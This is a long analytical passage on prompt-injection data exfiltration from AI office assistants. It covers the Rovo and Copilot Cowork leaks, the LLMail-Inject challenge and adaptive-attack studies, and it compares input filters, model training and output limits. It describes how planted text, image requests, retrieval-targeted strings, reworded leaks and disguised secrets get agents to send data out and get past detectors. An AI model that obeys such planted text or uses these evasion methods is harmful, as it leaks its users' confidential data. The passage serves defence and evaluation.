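Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, works across both and can connect to other services, including Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Drive. In August 2026, two security companies published separate reports of data leaking from Rovo.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo's tool for opening web pages did not check addresses that the model had composed. Anthropic had given Claude this basic protection a year earlier. Rovo's tool could leak data without the user's approval, and anyone who reopened the chat afterwards would have seen no sign of the leak.

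Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor found that data still leaked with search turned off, because the setting removed the tool that searches the web but left the one that opens pages. An administrator could easily have thought the setting stopped Rovo from making any requests to outside sites. That mistake matters more than it would in a product that leaks through the browser, because customers can't see Rovo's requests on their own networks and have few other controls.

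A company can test a switch like this itself by turning web search off, asking the assistant to open a harmless page on a server the company runs, and checking the server's log for a request.

PromptArmor reported the leak to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report and assigned a case number, but did not answer several follow-up messages over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published, and it is unclear whether Atlassian has fixed the leak since.

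The other report, Varonis's *RovoBlast*, published on 7 August, describes a one-click attack. As in Varonis's earlier attacks on Copilot, the victim followed a link to the genuine product, and text in the link entered the chat as if she had typed it. Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites on its own over many steps, then sent the data out.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast. That fix may not have addressed PromptArmor's finding, because Atlassian could have stopped RovoBlast by changing how Rovo handles links to its chat page, without changing the page-opening tool.

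Varonis described Rovo's defences against untrusted prompts as "almost non-existent", and said that one click was usually enough to make it retrieve and summarise sensitive material. Atlassian does not let customers remove Rovo completely, so Varonis advised them to disconnect services they don't use, block its access to legal, personnel and financial files, and switch off browsing agents where nobody needs them. PromptArmor's experience suggests checking the browsing setting after changing it. Varonis also recommended reviewing Rovo's logs, although Mascellino notes that the attack left a record resembling ordinary research.

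### How often models obey a planted page

The cases so far show only that a determined researcher can get data out of a particular product. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than two dozen models follow instructions on a planted page that wasn't tailored to them.

Rall and colleagues built a simple agent that could search a company's internal documents and fetch web pages. The documents contained a secret about a fictional project. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post that included instructions in white text on a white background. They counted an attack as successful if the agent looked up the secret and sent it to their server in a web request.

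The test used 89 planted texts, many adapted from well-known attacks, and 11 altered versions of each, for a total of 1,068 attempts against each model. The agent had no input filter and no limit on the addresses it could request, so the results depend only on the models.

The success rate was 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4 and 28.3% for the largest Qwen model. It was 6.0% for Claude 3 Haiku and zero for the later Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 nano and two small Amazon models also leaked nothing. Model size did not explain the differences. The 402-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick leaked in 10.1% of attempts, while an OpenAI model with 21 billion parameters leaked in 1.0%.

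Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's low rates to its training on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks tool outputs below the user. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it did not compare models with and without that training, and Google's and Amazon's models did about as well. Leaking the secret also required several correct steps, so a low success rate could mean either that a model ignored the instructions or that it tried to follow them and failed.

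Even so, the spread between models is good evidence that a developer's choices greatly affect how often a model obeys planted text. This is the strongest argument for improving the model itself. A company that replaced a model that obeys planted text 28% of the time with one that almost never does would stop most of the attacks in this collection without restricting what its assistant could open.

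The zeros are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt, because Rall and colleagues tried each text once and did not revise it after a failure. Radware revised its attempts after failures with Deep Research, and Paul did the same with Claude. Both got past the defences of companies whose models scored at or near zero in this test, although the models and products were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Rall and colleagues expect that repeated attempts with small changes would succeed more often.

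### Tests that only read the reply

Rall and colleagues counted requests that arrived at a server, whereas many safety tests check only the text of the model's answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a test would miss.

Lan and colleagues at eBay gave an agent a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically added the page's title, description and text to the prompt. The page contained instructions to send out the key. The researchers varied which of four parts of the page held the instructions, whether the page was delivered directly or through a redirect, and whether the agent was told to send the key whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

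The collecting server received at least one request in 423 runs, or 88%. It received none in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have caused the requests. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply gave no sign of the leak. Checking only the replies would therefore have revealed about 21 of the 423 leaks and given an attack success rate of around 4% instead of 88%.

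These rates don't carry over to commercial assistants. Lan and colleagues used one small, seven-billion-parameter model, put the key directly in its prompt and gave it hardly any standing instructions, all of which favoured the attacker. The gap between the two measurements is more likely to hold elsewhere, because a model writes its tool calls separately from its answer. In ShadowLeak, Paul's attack and the Rovo leak, the answers all looked normal.

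They also compared several defences on one version of the attack, running each defence 30 times. The table shows how often the agent tried to send the key and how often the key arrived.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around outside text | 30 | 30 |
| Both the instruction and the markers | 17 | 17 |
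| Allowlist of domains | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 25 | 0 |

The standing instruction helped, but the key still leaked in two thirds of the runs. Adding the markers to it changed the number of leaks by only three, which could be chance. With the allowlist, the model tried to send the key in every run, and the software stopped every request.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lan and colleagues chose a collecting server that was plainly not on the list, so any working allowlist would have blocked it. The leaks at Salesforce, Superhuman and Anthropic went through destinations that were on the list, which this experiment did not test. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and say that asking the user to approve every request is no substitute, since people usually can't tell which requests are legitimate. The block on suspicious-looking addresses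 is even weaker evidence, because it depends on an attacker choosing an address that looks suspicious.

Two filters that inspected the contents of each request also let nothing through, but their results are hard to interpret. With one, the agent made no attempts, though it had tried in every run without a defence. Such a filter acts only after the model has written a request, so it shouldn't affect whether the model writes one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided the kind of text the filter looks for, but their description of the filter doesn't mention any way the model could have known it was there.

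Their figures for keys sent in pieces are also odd. They report that part of the key appeared in the first request in 26% of those runs, but within the first three requests in only 16%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, since it includes the same runs. Splitting a secret plausibly makes a leak harder to spot, but these numbers don't reliably show how much harder.

A test of an output limit, such as the allowlist, should measure whether any data arrives at its destination. With the allowlist in place, the model tried to send data in all 30 runs but none left, so counting attempts would have recorded 30 failures. Counting attempts is appropriate when testing the model itself, because a well-trained model would not make any.

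A researcher who owns the receiving server can easily count the requests that arrive, but that server doesn't record requests sent elsewhere. A customer investigating a real leak doesn't know which server to look at, and the request never crossed the customer's own network. The vendor that made the request is best placed to keep a complete record, and could show customers every address its assistant has fetched for their staff.

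## Emails written by the assistant

Email exists to send information to other people, whereas images and web requests leak data as a side effect of showing a picture or looking something up. A company therefore can't stop the assistant's emails from carrying information out without losing the feature. It can only restrict who receives the emails, what they contain, or when they go out.

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks across Microsoft 365 with the user's own permissions. Microsoft let it write freely only to its own user, a restriction that looks safe.

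### Copilot Cowork's notes to its user

Cowork can send email through Outlook and post messages in Teams. Microsoft's *Application card* calls user approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". Before it sends an email, Cowork is supposed to pause and show the user a preview. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported in May 2026 that Cowork sent a message immediately if the recipient was the user herself, and that she had no setting to change this.

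Microsoft presumably thought a note to oneself was harmless. Its *Get started with Cowork* lists "actions involving other people" among those that need approval, and such a note seems to involve nobody else. Asking people to approve their own reminders and weekly summaries would also be annoying.

But the note could include images from outside sites. When the user opened it in Outlook or Teams, the program requested those images, and the requests carried private data to the attacker's server. In this case, the data was links that let anyone who had them download the user's files.

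Limiting the recipient therefore left another way for data to leak. The mail service delivered the note only to the user, but the program that displayed it then contacted a server that the approval rule did not cover.

Microsoft says it tested whether an attacker could manipulate Cowork into emailing unintended recipients or acting without proper approval. An email to the user could easily pass both tests, because she was a legitimate recipient and the rule required no approval.

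Using a more capable model didn't prevent the leak either. The planted text was in a skill file, a set of reusable instructions that the user had uploaded. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, though five trials are too few to establish a precise success rate. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models available. Opus leaked more files than the automatic setting did because it searched for recent documents more thoroughly.

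PromptArmor presented this as a risk in Cowork's design, not a specific bug, and reported no reply from Microsoft. Cowork became generally available in June, according to *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), dated 8 September, still told users, "You approve each action before it happens." It is unclear whether Microsoft has since removed the exception or changed how these messages load images. Microsoft did fix a separate leak from the sandbox where Cowork runs programs. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, the researchers reported that leak on 24 June and Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August.

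Customers can reduce the damage by blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining download links. But staff can then open those files only in a browser, not in the Word or Excel apps, and can't print them. That is a large restriction to place on a whole department because of one agent. Microsoft could deal with the images with less disruption by removing external images from the messages Cowork writes. Users would still get their summaries without having to approve them.

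### LLMail-Inject

The Cowork trials used one planted text against one product. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of results from a public challenge that Microsoft ran between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants wrote an email to a fictional employee whose assistant could read and send mail. They won a round if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address without the employee asking for it.

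The employee's own request was always harmless, such as asking for a summary of recent mail. Entrants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they knew which defences they faced and learned how far each attempt had got. They could try again as often as they liked.

The challenge had four retrieval levels. At Level 1 the assistant read the two most recent emails, including the entrant's, and at Level 2 it read the ten most recent. At Level 3 it searched the mailbox for a topic and read the ten most relevant emails, so the entrant's email had to match the search. Level 4 used the same kind of search, but the entrant also had to get the assistant to include a confidential profit forecast from another email in its message. Only Level 4 tested data theft, while the others tested whether the assistant would send an unauthorised message.

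Two of the defences were Microsoft's Spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources, and its Prompt Shields classifier. Another was an "LLM judge", a second language model that looked for planted instructions. TaskTracker compared the assistant's internal activations before and after it read the emails, to detect whether its task had changed. The last option combined all four. All of these were input filters. No software restricted whom the assistant could email, and nobody had to approve its messages.

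839 people made 461,640 attempts, 370,724 of them in the first phase, which used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The assistant retrieved the entrant's email in about 362,000 cases. The table shows how far the first-phase attempts got, including those that a detector caught. These didn't count as successes, but the challenge still recorded what the model did.

| Stage | Undetected attempts | Detected attempts |
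|---|---|---|
| All attempts in the group | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

About 24,400 attempts made the assistant write exactly the message the entrant wanted, and detectors caught 88% of them. The remaining 3,000, or 0.8% of all attempts, fully succeeded.

Only 4% of undetected emails made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 19% of detected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between hiding an instruction from the detector and getting the model to follow it. But entrants also sent some harmless emails to probe the defences, which may explain part of the difference.

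The 0.8% understates the risk, because a team that failed could revise its email and try again. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The next table gives that share for GPT-4o-mini at Level 4, where teams had to steal the forecast. It also shows how many attempts successful teams needed on average across all levels, and how often each defence wrongly flagged messages in a sample of 1,000 real work emails from the energy company Enron.

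| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | Not given | 10% |

The LLM judge was the best single defence in this phase, but combining the defences worked better. One in six teams that tried to steal the forecast still got past the combined defences. The number of attempts varied widely between teams, and a program would keep going to a 506th attempt, though a person might give up long before then.

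False alarms make the assistant less useful. If the estimator receives 50 emails a day and the combined defences flag a tenth of them, five never reach her assistant, and one of those might change a price in her tender. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that rate too high for a working product without further adjustment. The classifier flagged no ordinary emails, but it missed about 40% of the first-phase emails that had made the assistant call the tool. The judge missed 0.6% of them, and the best combinations missed 0.2%, or about 50 of the 25,323 emails in that test.

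Email is particularly hard to filter because ordinary work messages are full of instructions, as EchoLeak showed. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a detector should consider whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, and whether the user asked for the action.

More context made GPT-4o-mini easier to mislead. Attacking teams had the least success against it at Level 1, where it read only two emails. Spotlighting stopped nearly every attack on Phi-3 at the levels with more context, but possibly because the altered text confused the model too much for it to do its job. A test that counts only successful attacks would rate an assistant as secure even if it no longer worked.

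### The second phase and later models

Microsoft then updated the detectors, gave the model firmer standing instructions, and blocked first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. It reopened the challenge in March 2025. Teams made 90,916 more attempts, and none got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini.

This is the challenge's best result for input filtering. But the second phase used only Levels 1 and 2, so attackers didn't have to steal anything or get an email retrieved by a search. Microsoft also changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. In a later comparison on second-phase attacks, the judge detected 96.5%, down from 99.4% on first-phase attacks. The updated classifier's detection rate fell from 68% to 49%, while TaskTracker's exceeded 99% when it used newer models. The ranking of the detectors therefore depended on which attacks were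 used.

Abdelnabi and colleagues have since replayed attacks from the collection against models that were not in the challenge and counted how often each model called the email tool. The rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. It was 32% for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. GPT-5 had scored at most 0.2% on older agent tests, which use a few fixed attack templates.

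For an update to the paper, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new emails based on techniques from successful entries. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) worked against GPT-5.2. Newer models seem to be improving, but nobody revised the emails that failed, so a determined attacker could succeed more than 2% of the time.

An output limit might have done very well in this challenge. Every winning email had to make the assistant write to one particular address, so a list of permitted recipients that omitted that address would have blocked them all. That result would prove little, for the same reason as in Lan and colleagues' test of an allowlist. A fairer comparison must include what each limit misses and which ordinary work it stops.

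### Limits on a reply to a supplier

Suppose a steel supplier asks the estimator for her order number so it can release a delivery, and she tells her assistant to reply with the number. The assistant also reads the planted email in which the rival asks for her £4.2 million bid.

If the software sets the recipient, the assistant can reply only to the supplier and can't send the bid to the rival's address. The software should take the supplier's address from her contacts or from the message she chose to answer, because planted text can change an address that the model provides. The order number still reaches the supplier, but the assistant can't copy in a site manager who isn't on the list or ask a new supplier for a quote. The limit fails if the planted text comes from the supplier, or from someone who has taken over the supplier's mailbox, because the permitted recipient is then the attacker.

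If the assistant can only draft replies, the estimator has a chance to read each one before she sends it. She would probably notice her bid in a two-line message about an order number, but she might miss it in a four-page project update. The assistant can no longer reply while she is away, so a supplier who writes in the evening may have to wait until morning to release the steel.

Approving each message stops the same leak with less effort, because she only has to press a button for the assistant to send the email. Approving an email about one order number takes a few seconds. If she wants to send delivery dates to 40 suppliers, she will be tempted to skim the 40 previews. According to Microsoft's user instructions, Cowork has an "Approve All" button for several waiting actions and a "Don't ask again" option that skips the prompt for similar actions during the rest of the conversation. If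 she chooses "Don't ask again" for a harmless reply, a later email containing the bid could go out without a preview. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends that companies prohibit "Don't ask again" for email and other actions that change or send something.

Approval works poorly for scheduled tasks. Microsoft says Copilot may ask for approval when a user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can later run unattended. The user then approves emails before they are written and can't check their contents. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (October 2026), a tutorial, describes a setting that lets Cowork act automatically in the Windows 11 app. People evidently want fewer prompts, and each prompt they remove weakens approval as a limit on output.

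Restricting the assistant to plain text removes images, so opening the message can't trigger an image request. This would have prevented the leak through Cowork's notes. The supplier still gets the order number, but the assistant can't send a formatted table of quantities or include the firm's logo. The assistant could still write the bid in the text. Links also remain a risk, because many mail and chat programs make a written web address clickable, and some fetch a preview of it.

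A ban on attachments and links stops the assistant from sending the whole costing sheet or a link to download it. The assistant can still send the order number, but if the supplier also wants the signed purchase order or a link to the site drawings, the estimator has to send it herself. The ban doesn't stop the assistant from typing a short secret into the email, such as her bid, which is only a few characters long.

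For this reply, the software could fix the recipient, allow only plain text, and block attachments and links without making the assistant any less useful. The assistant could then send the reply unattended. The bid could leak only if it appeared in the text of the reply and the supplier was not entitled to see it. To catch that, either the estimator has to read the message or the software needs a record of which data each recipient may receive.

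## Tests of filters on what the assistant reads

If a filter reliably kept the rival's email from taking effect, the estimator would not have to make any of these choices. Her assistant could write to any supplier, attach the drawings and follow every link, because nothing it read could redirect it. The filter would also protect her from attacks that leak nothing, such as planted text that makes the assistant misreport the price of steel. Limits on outgoing data cannot stop those attacks.

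Developers mostly rely on classifiers, marking and training. A classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the assistant's, that scores each retrieved text for signs of planted instructions. The software withholds any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless text. A developer can add a classifier without changing the assistant's model, as Microsoft did in Copilot.

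Marking, as in Microsoft's Spotlighting, leaves outside text in the prompt but labels it as data. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model reads the request last. Both are easy to add, but they depend on the model following the user's request rather than instructions in the outside text.

Some defenses, such as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, train the model itself. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, was trained on examples of attacks to ignore planted instructions. Since this approach doesn't block anything, it affects the user only if the training makes the model worse at its job.

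### Whether planted text reaches the model

The assistant's own search already keeps out a good deal of planted text. It typically turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email unrelated to the question should therefore rank below a relevant one.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured this on 11 standard collections from search research, covering subjects such as news, finance and scientific abstracts. The search never retrieved a malicious text that they had planted without tailoring it to the question. Many earlier experiments skipped the search and placed the text directly in the model's input, so they overstated the danger from a careless attacker.

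A careful attacker can make the search retrieve planted text. Chang and colleagues added a short string of words to such text, using a program to choose words that matched a particular question, and the search then retrieved it almost every time. This worked with eight embedding models, the programs that turn text into numbers, and cost as little as $0.21 per question. In a test where many genuine emails dealt with the same subject, one planted email got a GPT-4o system to send out login keys in more than 80% of trials. The defences the researchers tried did not keep the planted text out of the results.

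The attacker has to guess what the user will ask, but that may not be hard in an office. The rival can be fairly sure that somebody at the firm will ask about Friday's tender. Search also gives no protection when the assistant reads the latest emails, whatever they contain.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers of input filters have often tested them on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested filters against attackers who adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit if such filters worked.

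Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten dealt with prompt injection, and the other two with users who try to get harmful material out of a model. They attacked each defence with a program that repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored how close it came to the goal, and used the best attempts to write new ones. In some experiments the program learned from its scores through reinforcement learning, and in others a language model wrote variations on earlier attempts. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

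Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, where an agent does office tasks such as handling email and calendars in the presence of planted text meant to make it do something else. The table gives results for seven of them, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack was a single standard template, and the adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries at each case. The last column leaves out cases where the adaptive attacker never succeeded.

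| Defence | User's tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
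| PIGuard classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect when tested only on the fixed attack. PIGuard held up best against the adaptive attacker, but the agent completed barely half as many of its user's tasks with it as without it. The claim that input filters leave an assistant's features intact is therefore true of marking but not of every classifier. An operator could raise PIGuard's threshold to recover some of those tasks, but nobody knows how much of its resistance to attacks would remain. Many of the successful attack texts read like ordinary workplace notes, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also catch real notes.

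Unlike the classifiers, MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the retrieved text and not from the user. With a Llama model as the agent, the adaptive attack beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know it was there and in 95% when the attacker had its full description, so secrecy helped, but not much.

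Training fared no better. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker raised it to 96%. The attacker did need more tries, with a median of 37 compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model. The training did not visibly reduce usefulness, since Meta SecAlign completed 73% of its tasks and the ordinary model completed 57%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how misleading a fixed test can be. With no added defence, it resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced that to 47%, the best result in the comparison, although Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too. In 29 cases that both people and the program attempted, at least one human contestant succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69% within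 its 800 tries.

These attackers had advantages that the estimator's rival lacks. They saw what the agent did after each attempt, and against the classifiers they also saw the detector's confidence score. The rival sends an email and usually learns nothing unless the bid arrives, though he could subscribe to the same assistant and practise on his own mailbox. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could be relied on at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break them. Their percentages are therefore a poor forecast of losses in ordinary use, but they are strong evidence that a filter should not be the only thing protecting a secret.

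The team did not attack designs such as CaMeL, in which software sets a fixed plan for the assistant before the assistant reads any outside text. In most of the team's cases the attack would certainly have failed against such designs, though the team says they suit fewer tasks.

### Rewording the same leak

Rahman and Kim (2026) studied the effect of wording alone in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent a made-up secret, told it to protect the secret, and asked it to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to send, so nothing left the computer.

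GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack in all 200 attempts. Rahman and Kim then took a leak it had always refused and reworded it to read as a routine part of the job. Across eight versions, including the original, GPT-4o leaked in 40% of attempts, and it leaked every time with the two most effective wordings. In a separate run, deleting the instruction to protect the secret made little difference, raising the agent's leak rate from 32% to 38%. Apparently the model did not treat the reworded step as a disclosure, so it did not apply the instruction.

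Rahman and Kim also tried two published kinds of defence on a small Llama model. One gave the web page its own channel, separate from the trusted instructions, and the other was SecAlign, a smaller relative of Meta SecAlign. Neither gave measurable protection. The reworded attacks succeeded 39% of the time with the separate channel and 33% with SecAlign, against 21% with no defence. Rahman and Kim attribute the differences to chance variation between runs, but the separate channel may have made the attacks more successful. Its rate was 18 percentage points higher than with no defence, while the two identical runs they report for GPT-4o differed by only eight.

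SecAlign was working as designed. It blocked a standard attack in all 20 trials, while the attack succeeded every time against the ordinary model. But SecAlign had been trained against attacks on written answers, and here it had to protect a secret in an agent with tools. This is the usual problem with training on examples. The model learns to resist the attacks it has seen and similar ones, but the developer can't easily predict which attacks will count as similar.

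Some of their other results favour filtering input. A separate model whose only task was to look for instructions to disclose a secret caught the reworded attacks in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. A model may miss such instructions when it is also summarising the page. However, Rahman and Kim had told the detector exactly what to look for and did not let an attacker adapt to it. ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in 48 trials when asked to summarise some of the same pages, although its underlying model had leaked through OpenAI's developer service. They could not tell which of ChatGPT's layers accounted for the difference, and with only 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%.

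An output check that reads content had the same weakness as a filter that reads incoming text. Rahman and Kim built one that searched each outgoing request for the secret. When the planted text included an instruction to disguise the secret, the check reduced the leak rate only from 57% to 50%. They then improved the check to undo the disguises they had thought of, and it stopped every leak that used them. But when they tried three new disguises, the model leaked the secret every time with one of them, and the improved check never caught it.

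So where an output limit sits matters less than what it has to recognise. An attacker can change the wording of an email or the form of a secret in almost endless ways, but a rule about destinations doesn't depend on either. An allowlist blocked every attack in this experiment, although, as in Lan and colleagues' test, it did not include the attacker's server.

### Scores for 2026 models

Model developers now publish their own results on injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company that organises contests in attacking AI systems. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks from those contests that had worked on several models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or moving money.

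Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Within 15 tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The other companies' models ran as their makers offer them to the public, while the Claude models ran without Anthropic's extra filters against injection. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a model tend to work best on it.

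For an assistant that reads mail and acts through tools, the closest category is tool use, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries. This is the best evidence in favour of training, and a developer choosing a model today has strong reason to consider it. The weakest category was operating a computer through its screen, at 4.1%. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding test, but on screen-based tasks 17.8% of single attempts worked, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

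The coding figure for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 4.8, an older model that answers instead when one of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous subjects triggers. According to the card, this happened in about half of the coding runs. The two models had almost identical success rates.

The benchmark is also a fixed collection of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore also had Gray Swan run an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the program on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to the newest models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% of the program's attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

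Anthropic also uses input filters it calls probes, which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell to 2.1%, and the number of scenarios that the program beat fell to 18. This is a large improvement from an input filter, but the program still succeeded in nearly half the scenarios.

### What repeated attempts add up to

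If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 69 has an even chance. If the developer cuts the share that gets through to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance. So when a filter becomes ten times as good, the attacker has to send ten times as many emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

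The formula fits the Gray Swan benchmark well. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula predicts a 1.0% success rate after 15 attempts, which matches Gray Swan's measurement. The formula fits less well at higher rates. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

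The formula overestimates the attacker's success because some targets are much harder than others. If ten of 100 assistants give way to one attempt in ten and the other 90 never do, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker has beaten about ten assistants, not the 63 that the formula predicts. The same thing happened in Gray Swan's coding test. The next table compares the number of scenarios the attacker won with the number the formula would give if all 40 were equally hard.

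| Claude model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios won, by the formula | Scenarios won, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 with probes | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one of their effective attacks, and a version picked at random worked 52% of the time. At that rate, three independent tries would succeed at least once in 89% of cases, while trying three different versions succeeds in 96%. Writing a new kind of attack was much harder, as 13 new ideas all failed in 130 attempts. But an attacker can reuse an attack that already works, and small changes to it are easy to make.

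An attacker can also repeat an attack by sending the same text to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If all the recipients use the same assistant, these attempts are not independent, because a text that misleads the assistant once will probably mislead it again. Most such emails would then fail with every recipient, and an occasional one would succeed with a large share of them. An average success rate hides that risk, which should be the main worry for a vendor with millions of customers.

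Repeated attempts put an attacker at risk of detection if someone is watching. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need practice and the failures may show up before an attack succeeds. This helps only if the attacker practises on the company's own mailbox.

### The UK centre's position

In the December 2025 post, David C doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection. That doubt applies to all the filters in this section, though they are still worth using to make attacks harder. David C warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword those phrases in endless ways. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

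The post recommends putting more of the effort into fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The adaptive tests support that advice, but they don't prove the flaw is permanent, since every filter tested was an early attempt and newer models have scored better.

Three months later, OpenAI was more optimistic than the centre about the model itself. It expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, although such a model won't always be practical or affordable. It is less optimistic about separate classifiers, which it says usually miss fully developed attacks. In OpenAI's tests, an email that outside researchers had reported in 2025 misled ChatGPT half the time.

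Gray Swan's coding results count against the idea that more intelligent models resist attacks better. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often per attempt as attacks on the less capable Sonnet 5. The comparison with an employee is also limited, because a fraudster who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

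In practice OpenAI and David C give similar advice. OpenAI compares its agent to a customer service worker: some callers are certain to fool the worker, so the employer caps the refunds each worker can give. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rival has no right to see the costing sheet, so an assistant that had read his email could not open the sheet or pass on its contents. This would protect the estimator from him, but she could no longer ask questions that needed both her own figures and a stranger's email, and much of the work of preparing a tender involves such questions.

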